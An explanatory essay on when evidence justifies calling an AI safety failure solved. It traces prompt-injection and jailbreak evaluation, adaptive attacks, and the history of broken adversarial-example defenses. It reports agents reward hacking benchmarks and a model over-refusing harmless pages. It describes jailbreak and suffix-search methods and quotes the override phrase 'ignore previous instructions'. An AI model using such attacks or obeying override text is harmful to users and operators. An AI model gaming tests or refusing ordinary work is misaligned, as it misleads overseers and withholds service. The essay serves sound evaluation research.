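# When evidence justifies declaring an AI safety failure mode solved

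## What it means to say that an AI failure has been solved

A *failure mode* is a describable way in which an AI system goes wrong. Examples include an email assistant obeying instructions hidden in a message and an agent blackmailing a user. Developers and outside researchers try to remove such failures by retraining the model, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting what the system can do. They often then make a *closure claim*, which is a claim that a named failure mode no longer occurs or is now rare enough to stop working on. The usual evidence is a low failure rate on a particular test.

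A low failure rate on a test can be accurate and still mislead. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, to redirect the system. MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to ignore such instructions, and its developers reported that attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time on a public test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for new attacks on the same model in the same setting, and these attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Both figures can be right, because different attacks produced them. Attack success rates against several other defenses also rose from near zero to above 90%.

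### Basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. In AgentDojo, the benchmark in the MetaSecAlign example, an AI agent carries out tasks in simulated banking and office software while the data it works with contains planted instructions to do something else. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attack works. For example, if 3 of 200 runs are hijacked, the ASR is 1.5%.

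Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who is attacking. A *jailbreak* is an input a user gives a model to obtain help it should refuse, for instance by presenting a request for weapon instructions as research for a spy novel. In a *prompt injection*, the user is usually the victim. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre: a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

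A *threat model* specifies who the attacker is, what they know, what access they have and how much time and money they can use. For an email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who can send it messages, sees only its replies and has one day to attack. An important part of a threat model is whether the attacker can react to the defense. A *static attack*, such as a stored message that begins "ignore previous instructions", is written in advance and reused unchanged against every defense. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs or optimizes the attack against the particular defense, for example by reading each refusal and rewording the next message.

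Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected prompt injections from live websites and replayed them against AI agents that browse the web. The attacks it reports on succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged, but their success rate reached up to 95.41% after a program revised them based on the agent's responses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that defenses that scored well on static attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of adaptive attacks, because the static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive figure covers only 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

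Published scores do not always make clear whether a model was tested only against known attacks or also against attackers that adapt. VentureBeat compared safety documentation from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, while Anthropic reported success rates for an attacker that rewrote its attempts. A reader could learn little about which model was safer by comparing these figures.

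### Five claims behind one word

Somebody who calls a failure "solved" may be claiming any of the following:

1. The reported case no longer works.
2. The failure rate on a test is near zero.
3. No attacker within a stated budget succeeds.
4. The failure is impossible under stated assumptions.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

An invented example shows how each claim can be true while the next is false. A travel agency runs a chatbot that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A fraudster sends a hotel receipt with an instruction to issue a refund written in white text on a white background, and the chatbot pays €400 to the fraudster's card. The agency's engineers add a filter, resend the receipt fifty times and see no refund, so the reported case no longer works. Then they write 200 other emails that use the same trick in different words, and the chatbot pays out on 60.

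In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that passed benchmark tasks without doing the intended work, often by finding the reference solution in a software project's version history. They call a repair *route closure* if replaying the recorded exploit no longer works. In their case studies, a patch could pass that check and still leave the same information accessible by another route.

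The agency's engineers retrain the chatbot, and it pays out on only one of 200 new emails, a near-zero rate of 0.5%. But a fraudster who sends thirty emails, and reads each reply before writing the next, still gets a refund. The Decoder reports a real example of this pattern from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong prompt injection got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. With ten attempts the figure was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%.

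So the agency hires testers, explains the defense to them and pays for 200 hours of attacks, none of which gets a refund. This is close to what Luo and colleagues call *empirical channel closure*, where fresh attempts within a stated budget find no other way to cause the same failure. Their own final patches met that standard. The agency now has good evidence for its claim about a 200-hour attacker. But the chatbot can still send money to any card, and a tester who keeps going out of curiosity finds a prompt that works in hour 230.

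The engineers then change the design so that ordinary software outside the language model sends every refund to the card that paid for the booking, whatever the chatbot writes. If that software has no bugs and the card records are correct, no refund can go to a stranger. Web developers achieved something similar with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a website form. As David C explains, "parameterised queries" keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database can never execute it, and such attacks are now rare on websites. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix inside the model, and recommends constraints outside it.

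Some evidence suggests that outside constraints hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that checks an agent's actions against a policy. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack designed to get around it did no better, at 2.6%. The researchers wrote that attack by hand, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

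Guarantees also fail when one of their assumptions is false. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that any formal proof of security must start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Herley's examples include Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. Its proof of security assumes that a certain calculation is too hard for an attacker to do. If someone finds a fast way to do it, the key is exposed, even though the proof contains no error.

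The travel agency's refund rule is sound under its assumptions, but the agency may still find the remaining risk unacceptable, because its staff can change the card on a booking by telephone and a caller with a convincing story can persuade them to do so. Conversely, if refunds could never exceed €20, the agency might accept a chatbot's occasional payments to the wrong person as a business expense, even if none of the other four claims were true.

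An attack success rate cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on what is at stake and who bears the loss. OpenAI takes this view of its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to reduce real-world risk. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) model the choice economically in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In their model, an attacker gives up once the defender finds and repairs flaws fast enough to make searching for them unprofitable. When extra testing is expensive, the defender does better to stop short of that point and bear the expected loss.

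The weakness of this fifth claim is that a developer can make it without saying what would count against it. In its safety framework, for example, Anthropic promised that for sufficiently capable models it would explain how it had mitigated the risks of misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objected that the framework set out no process for collecting the evidence.

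### What a failed search proves

One working attack proves that a system is insecure. Proving that it is secure would require trying every possible attack and seeing them all fail. Herley concludes that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues apply the same logic to language models, where the most an evaluator can do is try hard to break a defense and fail.

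The value of a test that finds no failures depends on how hard the evaluators tried to cause one. In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, invited the public to make it reveal a secret file, and received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. None succeeded, according to *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), and by June the count had reached 6,000 without a leak. This is real evidence that a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, with about fifteen lines of security instructions can resist casual attackers. But most senders made a single attempt and did not follow up on the agent's replies. After a few hundred attacks the agent also began to skip emails as likely injections, so many later messages tested an agent that already suspected an attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt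 injection since 2022, took the result as a sign that developers' training was working, but not as a guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of how thorough a search was. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many findings from *red-teaming*, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail before others do, may be one attack repeated thousands of times. A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, describes an automated adaptive attack that learns from partial successes. Against most configurations, the attack never had a first success to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claim to static attacks.

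Under strict conditions, repeated testing and repair can find and fix every attack. Majumdar and Chavan consider a finite list of N possible attacks. In each round of testing, every attack that still works has a probability of at least ε of being found. The defender fixes every attack found, and no later update undoes a fix. The probability that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovery per round, this bound falls below 5% after about 990 rounds.

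Each condition is hard to meet for a language model. An attack that no tester would think of has zero probability of being discovered, and retraining can undo earlier repairs. The list of attacks also grows as models accept longer inputs and use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the list is endless, the defender can eventually handle each attack and still have some other attack open at every moment.

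### Failures that nobody is trying to cause

Many AI failures occur without an adversary looking for the worst case. For example, a chatbot invents a legal citation, or a coding agent cheats on a test because cheating is the easiest way to pass. For these failures, the average rate over a representative sample of ordinary use estimates how often users will encounter them. One failure in such a sample does not refute a claim that the failure is rare.

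Luo and colleagues measured a failure of this type, *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. On one set of programming tasks, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed violations in 96 tasks. The models did not all pass the same tasks, which could distort the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4, so differences in which tasks the models passed do not explain most of the improvement.

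An average failure rate has to be read alongside the volume of use. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations happens a hundred times a day in a service with a million daily conversations, which is trivial if the failure is a misspelled name but intolerable if it is advice that could kill someone. The boundary between average-case and adversarial failures also isn't fixed, because a capable agent under pressure to pass a test does some searching for shortcuts itself, and when engineers block one it may find another. A low average failure rate on old tasks is therefore weaker evidence about how such an agent will behave on new ones.

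### The costs of closing too early and of never closing

A team that wrongly believes a failure is gone moves its researchers to other work, stops monitoring for the failure and gives the system more access. Attackers rarely succeed immediately, so a team that stops monitoring loses early warning of an attack. David C recommends logging an agent's failed actions because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attempt.

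Refusing ever to declare a failure solved also has a drawback. Herley observes that protective measures accumulate, because new attacks can always justify adding one, while the absence of attacks never proves that an existing one is unnecessary. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account, which would require a person with a hundred accounts to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π.

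Defenses against AI failures can make systems less useful. When Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to spot injected web pages, the highest-scoring one, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to process between 25% and 30% of all the pages, and if refusals count as flags, its false alarm rate rises from under 9% to more than 20%. The Progent defense withstood attack, but the agent under attack completed only 27.1% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 45.2% without the defense. To keep such measures from accumulating, Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. If those conditions arise and no difference appears, there is a reason to drop the measure.

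## 2013 to 2020: defenses for image classifiers and how they were broken

Researchers studying image classifiers found that a defense could have a low attack success rate without being secure, years before developers had to defend chatbots. Between 2015 and 2020 they proposed dozens of defenses, and other researchers broke most of those they retested. In this field a single formula can specify the threat model, so researchers can retest a defense against exactly the attacker specified in the original claim.

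### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible label. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a picture the network labels correctly usually has a nearly identical version that it labels wrongly. Such a version is called an *adversarial example*. To explain how accurate networks could have this flaw, the paper suggested that adversarial examples may be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every picture in it. If so, high accuracy on ordinary pictures is not evidence that a network has no adversarial examples.

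A common definition of "near-identical" is that no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker's problem is then:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the picture, y its correct label and f the classifier. L is the *loss*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Nobody can try every δ, so attackers use the *gradient*, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. They then adjust the picture to raise the loss, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

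Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, created adversarial examples in a single step by moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. An ε of 0.007, too small to see, was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. They argued that networks behave roughly linearly, so many tiny changes add up. If n pixel values each move by ε in the harmful direction and the weights have an average size of m, the output moves by εmn. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the output moves by 7, although no pixel looks different.

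A stronger attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), takes many small steps and brings the picture back within the ε limit after each one.

### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that a retraining method called defensive distillation cut attack success on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. A classifier's last step turns raw scores, called *logits*, into probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant T, the "temperature", during training. The probabilities from one network trained this way are then used as labels to train a second network of the same shape. T is set back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

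In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported that defensive distillation also stopped the one-step gradient attack (*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*). The same month, Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and made distilled networks give the label they chose to 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*). In August, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented three new attacks that succeeded against distilled networks on 100% of the images tested.

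The paper also explains why the older attacks had failed:

1. Training divides the logits by T, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.
2. In use, nothing divides the logits any more. The probability of the winning label comes out at almost exactly 1 and the others at almost exactly 0.
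3. The computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the tiny remainders round to zero, and the gradient does too.
4. An attack that follows the gradient now has no direction to go in. It stops where it started and reports failure.
5. The adversarial examples are still there, not much farther from the original pictures than before.

This is *gradient masking*, in which a defense makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Papernot and colleagues had attributed their gains to distillation shrinking gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. In hindsight, that figure measured how much distillation obstructed the search for adversarial examples.

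Carlini and Wagner got around it by working with the logits directly. To make the network assign a chosen label t, one of their attacks solves:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the altered picture x′ close to the original x. Z stands for the logits, so the second term shrinks as the logit for label t rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops shrinking once t leads by κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. With an older attack, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the success rate from 91% to 0.5%. With the new attack, temperature was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with how much a picture had to be changed.

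Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the one-step attack still failed on distilled networks after they had corrected for the oversized logits. A defense can evidently stop a particular attack for reasons nobody understands and still offer little protection.

### 2017: ten detectors

Because adversarial examples were hard to classify correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten such detectors and broke all of them to some degree.

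Two of the detectors were networks trained on a mixture of normal and adversarial pictures of handwritten digits. They caught about 98% of strong attacks when the attacker did not know a detector was present. When the attacker knew about the detector and included it in the optimization, they caught none, and the attacker had to alter the pictures only about 10% more. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images. This difference came from the digit data, in which the digits sit in the middle of an empty frame and ordinary attacks left faint marks on the border. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

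The best of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures whose label was unstable. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced this to a badly scaled objective in the attack and rewrote it to fool many randomized copies of the network at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have credited the detector with robustness it didn't have. The detector did make attacks harder, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". On CIFAR-10, an attacker needed changes about five times larger, though these were still invisible.

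*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked defenses that combined several detectors and found them not significantly harder to fool than the individual detectors.

### 2018: nine defenses from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist a *white-box* attacker, who knows the network's weights and how the defense works. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, staying within each paper's threat model.

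"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) describes three ways a defense can make the gradient useless to an attacker, and a way around each. Some defenses include a step with no usable gradient, such as sorting pixel values into bins. The attacker runs the real defense forward but computes the gradient using a smooth function that approximates that step. Other defenses transform the image at random, so the gradient from one run misleads the attacker on the next. The attacker gets around this by averaging gradients over many runs. A third group passes the image through a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables to bypass the long computation.

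One randomized defense's developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

Another defense, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. The original paper already contained evidence of a problem with its evaluation. Its developers reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network and transferred. An attacker with full knowledge should never do worse than one who knows less, so the white-box attack was not working properly. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

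### Warning signs and the 2019 guidelines

Athalye and colleagues turned such anomalies into a list of symptoms. If the attack is searching properly, none of the following should happen:

- A one-step attack beats an attack that takes many steps.
- An attacker without access to the gradient beats one who has it.
- Random noise turns up adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.
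- An attacker with no limit on ε still fails on some pictures, even though that attacker could replace the whole picture with another one.

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published guidelines for testing defenses in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A defense needs a threat model precise enough for an experiment to contradict the defense's claim. The evaluation should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. It should rely mainly on adaptive attacks, because existing attacks and their default settings suit older defenses. Evaluators should check that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the attack's success rate, report accuracy on unaltered pictures too, and release their code and trained models. An attacker who exceeds the stated ε may have learned something useful, but has not broken the defense.

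Under the guidelines, evaluators should also score each picture by the classifier's worst result across all attacks. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the pictures and a second attack fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but a real attacker would use whichever attack works on each picture, which reduces accuracy to 0%.

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow their checklist mechanically. They expected some completely ineffective defenses to satisfy every item, and noted that some of the strongest known defenses did not.

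### 2020: thirteen defenses whose developers had mostly tried

By 2020 the advice had changed how developers tested their defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses from three top conferences and broke all of them. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they reported every result, and the teams behind twelve of the defenses confirmed the findings.

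The table gives a selection from the 2018 and 2020 retests. The limit on pixel changes varies from row to row.

| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy in the retest | Retest by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the picture) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
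| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 44% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The new attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried. "Ensemble diversity", which trains several networks to make different errors, shows how much measured accuracy can depend on attack settings. Its developers had run several standard attacks for only ten steps each. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps cut it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%, a different type of attack to 5%, and repeating that attack to zero. None of these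 changes was ingenious, but an evaluator who stopped partway through would have reported a higher accuracy.

The paper on the error-correcting defense reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ε of 0.5 and cited the downward slope of its accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because a distortion of that size is enough to turn any picture into uniform gray, so accuracy should have been no better than guessing. They found an unstable calculation in the code, removed it and broke the defense.

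Not every retest reduced a defense's accuracy to near zero. Tramèr and colleagues had expected asymmetrical adversarial training to resist their attacks, because its developers "seemed to have done everything right". But the developers had tested it with an attack whose objective could raise every detector's score equally, leaving the answer unchanged. An attack with a better objective lowered accuracy to 37%, and adding more steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. The defense probably did provide some robustness, though less than adversarial training alone would have.

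Tramèr and colleagues end with an informal rule that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. Surviving known attacks, including adaptive attacks on earlier defenses, is therefore only a sanity check.

### Adversarial training: a partial fix that held

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 kept their claimed accuracy, and both were versions of *adversarial training*. The idea is to attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the results. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this in 2014 with their one-step attack, and the error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network can learn to resist a one-step attack by masking its gradient. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), used the many-step PGD attack instead. Their method looks for the weights θ that solve:

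minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described at the start of this section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, with an ε of 0.031, it still labeled 47% of pictures correctly. The same attack reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. The defense's developers had run all the checks for gradient masking and had claimed only partial robustness.

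Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the attack used in training. When combined with thermometer encoding, it achieved 30% accuracy under attack, well below adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the training attack, so the training data lacked the examples the network needed to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect in several of their thirteen cases. Adding a second defense had made a working one less effective while raising the reported score.

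Progress since then has been slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a robustness testing tool, took ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, and their accuracy under attack at an ε of 8/255 ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. Even the best of these models, which the paper describes as state of the art, mislabels about three in ten pictures under attack, on a task with only ten labels. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much robust training reduces ordinary accuracy, drew 98 models for this setting from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024.

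These scores are upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them. For example, AutoAttack only partly broke two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. The networks are also robust mainly to the kind of change they trained on. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection under other measures of distance.

### Randomized smoothing: a proof within a radius

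Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different route and proved that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. Their method takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of a picture, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label under this noise, and pB an upper bound on the probability of every other label. Then the answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

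R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Distance here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.0 could change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels out of 255 each.

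Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the worst classifier that fits the measurements. With two labels, its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the winning label's probability under that classifier drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers it from 99% to about 91%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. Any real classifier with the same measurements does at least as well, so the label is safe up to that distance. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the method could handle large networks when other proof techniques could not.

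The certificate leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only changes that are small in the L2 norm. A slight rotation of the picture can move it much farther than R.
- It says that the label will not change, not that the label is right.
- Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network. The method estimates them by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, not with certainty.
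- Each certificate belongs to one picture. As the 2019 guidelines point out, proofs of this type say nothing about pictures that nobody has checked.

The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that got 67% right without any attack. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, using a classifier that got 44% right without any attack. But a stronger attack cannot lower the certified figures, while it can lower accuracy measured by testing against particular attacks.

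### Can AI systems now break defenses automatically?

Nicholas Carlini took part in all four rounds of attacks, from 2016 to 2020, which suggests that few people were doing this work well. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning by hand. If that were still true, a defense might go unbroken for years just because no expert had found time to attack it.

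*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) measured how well language models could break image-classifier defenses. Its agent broke 75% of defenses written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of real ones from the research literature. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defenses. These figures are old by the standards of AI progress. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that autonomous AI agents had devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents wrote and tested variants, building on a library of earlier attacks, and did significantly worse without it. They attacked language models, so the result does not update the 21% figure for image defenses, but it shows that agents can now do part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues reserved for experts. Evaluators can run such a search on a defense before they publish a claim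 about it.

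## 2022 to 2024: chatbot defenses tested against known attacks

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, research on attacks shifted from image classifiers to language models. The threat model became much looser, because a chatbot's user can type anything, whereas an attacker on an image classifier could change each pixel by at most ε. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* adds that success became harder to measure. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, unlike checking whether a label is wrong. Researchers usually leave that judgment to another language model, which makes mistakes and may itself be fooled by an attack.

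### Refusal training and replayed jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of web text, some of which explains how to do harmful things. They then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *refusal training*, the examples show answers that people have judged safe and refusals of harmful requests. This makes a refusal the most probable reply to a harmful request, but it does not delete what the model learned from the web text.

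In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two reasons why refusal training fails. First, developers also train models to follow instructions, and a prompt can make following instructions conflict with refusing. Second, models understand many kinds of text, such as encoded messages, that the safety examples did not cover.

The first jailbreaks were prompts that users wrote by hand and posted online. A developer could train the model on similar prompts, then test whether it refused the published one. This test was easy to run and gave a clear result, but it showed only that the reported prompt no longer worked. Outsiders could not always confirm even that, because companies often update their models without announcing it.

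### Automated suffix search

Handwritten jailbreaks took ingenuity and broke easily, so blocking them one at a time looked like progress. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced the ingenuity with a search program. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a *suffix*, a string of tokens that often looks like gibberish. The program doesn't aim for a particular harmful answer. It only tries to make the reply begin by agreeing to the request, because a model writes one token at a time and, having started to comply, usually continues:

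minimize −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix) over all possible suffixes

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the program uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token replacements. It runs the model on a random selection of them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Adding up the loss over several requests and models produces a single suffix that works on many requests. This is a *universal jailbreak*, one method that gets past a model's safeguards on most or all forbidden requests in a domain.

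The program got Vicuna, an openly available model, to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. In a stricter test, which required the model to output an exact string, the program succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the best earlier search. Other researchers' searches had been too weak, which is why they had reported that they could not build a reliable automatic attack on such models.

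Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models that the program had no access to. Success rates reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why the suffixes transferred so well to OpenAI's models. If so, Claude's rate may be low partly because Claude had little in common with Vicuna.

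Zou, Wang and colleagues informed the companies before publishing. A company could block the published suffixes, but anyone with the program could generate new ones. They doubted, based on the record of image defenses, that developers could repair a model after it had learned to produce harmful content.

### HarmBench and R2D2

Papers on automated attacks multiplied, and their results were hard to compare. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine ways that papers scored attacks. Most papers ignored the length of the reply shown to the scorer, a setting that could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed such settings and supplied 510 harmful behaviors to test. Its first comparison ran 18 attacks on 33 models and found that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though no attack worked on all of them.

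HarmBench reserved 410 of its behaviors for final testing and asked developers not to tune their defenses on them. That made the harmful requests, but not the attack methods, new to the model. The distinction mattered for R2D2, a defense Mazeika and colleagues introduced in the same paper.

R2D2 applies adversarial training, the method that had worked best for image classifiers, to a chatbot. Suffix search needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a small model, too long to start afresh at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and went on improving them as the model changed. In each of 500 rounds, the program did the following:

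1. It drew eight attacks from the pool and ran five more steps of suffix search on each.
2. It adjusted the model's weights to make the agreeing opening less likely and a refusal more likely.
3. It trained on ordinary conversations as well, to keep the model useful.

Suffix search then succeeded against R2D2 only 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the next most robust model, a version of Meta's Llama 2. But R2D2 did much worse against attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. Two of these attacks succeeded 48% and 61% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues pointed out this weakness themselves and suggested training against several kinds of attack.

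In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first posted in April 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) raised the attack success rate against R2D2 to 100% on a set of 50 harmful requests. Their usual attack, which combined a handwritten prompt with a suffix found by random search, reached only 12%. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a prompt containing an example of the unwanted behavior for the model to imitate. That prompt alone succeeded 90% of the time, and adding random search raised the rate to 100%.

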